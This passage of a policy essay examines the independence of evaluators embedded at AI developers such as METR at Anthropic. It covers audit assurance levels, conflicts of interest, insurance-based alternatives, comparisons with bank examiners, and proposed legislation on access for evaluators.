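- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
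- **AAL-3** would take still less for granted. The methods and organisations it needs do not exist yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is also not yet feasible.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to be moving towards AAL-2, at least in the depth of its access. OpenAI's pilots look further away, since each covers a narrow subject. Both are still far from AAL-4, which is a reason not to expect evaluators to settle whether a company is sincere. If auditors can't yet rule out that a company is deceiving them about its systems, they can hardly certify what thousands of employees believe.

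The paper proposes that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change. It would combine occasional deep studies with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. It lists culture among the slower-moving subjects, but culture may change faster than that in this industry. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in one day, and a September assessment of its culture might have been out of date by the following week. Auditors could reasonably treat an event like that as a reason for an extra review.

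Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organizations that could gain influence and perhaps income if its recommendations were adopted. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and it makes sense to consult people who have tried to do audits when designing them.

### Friends, favours and fees

The strongest criticism of today's arrangements is that each company picks its own evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the same problem in several American proposals for licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a verifier. Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification by an approved verifier would help a company in court. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under these schemes, so a strict verifier could lose clients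 to a lenient one.

The article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a company would lose its own money, which gives it a reason to be strict. This might work well for ordinary accidents, but it is less convincing for disasters that could bankrupt both the insurer and the AI company.

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but Gyges argues that METR still lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Olson reports that sceptics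 also point to financial ties between METR and Anthropic, and that many safety organisations employ people who used to work at the leading AI companies.

Few people know how to evaluate these systems, and most of them have worked or made friends in the same small field. An evaluator with no ties might not know where to look. This justifies disclosing and managing the ties, but it doesn't make them harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a body to audit the auditors. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

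METR's conduct so far also suggests some independence. It disclosed in its November report that its host had removed most of the best evidence, and NPR reports that its findings prompted concern and calls for new regulation. A compliant evaluator would probably have written a blander report. But Amodei was already asking for rules to slow AI development, so a report that the pace was alarming did not contradict his position. METR would show its independence more clearly by publishing a finding that embarrassed Anthropic's managers, for example that they had ignored a warning from their own staff.

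Even evaluators who arrive as strangers may start to share a team's assumptions and want to spare its feelings after a year of eating lunch together. They also become better at spotting what is odd, because they know what a normal week looks like. Companies and evaluators could limit this bias by replacing some of the evaluators each year and having people who have never met the company's staff review the draft reports. Using several organisations also helps if they examine overlapping subjects. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different focus, so one is less likely to catch what another has missed.

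### What bank examiners can demand

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Their daily work may be similar, but their legal positions are very different. American law gives federal examiners the right to inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiners, limit the number of questions they ask, or end the visit because it dislikes the results.

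Banks do pay fees that fund much of this supervision, which suggests that who pays the supervisor matters less than who chooses it. But banks can sometimes influence that choice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some lenders changed their legal form to get a regulator they expected to be more lenient.

A legal right of access doesn't stop evaluators from getting too close to a company either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were often too deferential to the banks. The supervisors had far stronger powers than METR has, but many were reluctant to use them.

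AI evaluators may be able to tell the public more than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings confidential. METR, Apollo and Transluce intend to publish theirs, though with gaps. A regulator could read the full findings itself and let the evaluators publish a version with a note of what is missing.

In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require the leading developers to have evaluators inside their labs, along with risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Such a law would address the complaint that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, but it would not by itself make the evaluators independent. If companies could still choose the evaluators, define their questions and redact their reports, the law would mostly make the present arrangements permanent.

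A law could also let any employee speak to an evaluator in private without the company's approval, and make it illegal to punish her for it. It could require evaluators to look at how managers respond to warnings, as the Dutch central bank's supervisors do when they sit in on board meetings. Those supervisors have legal powers and an explicit interest in behaviour, and no evaluator at an American AI company has both. Even they depend partly on staff being candid. An examiner can make a manager state when he read a written warning, but she may never hear about a concern that a junior tester kept to herself.
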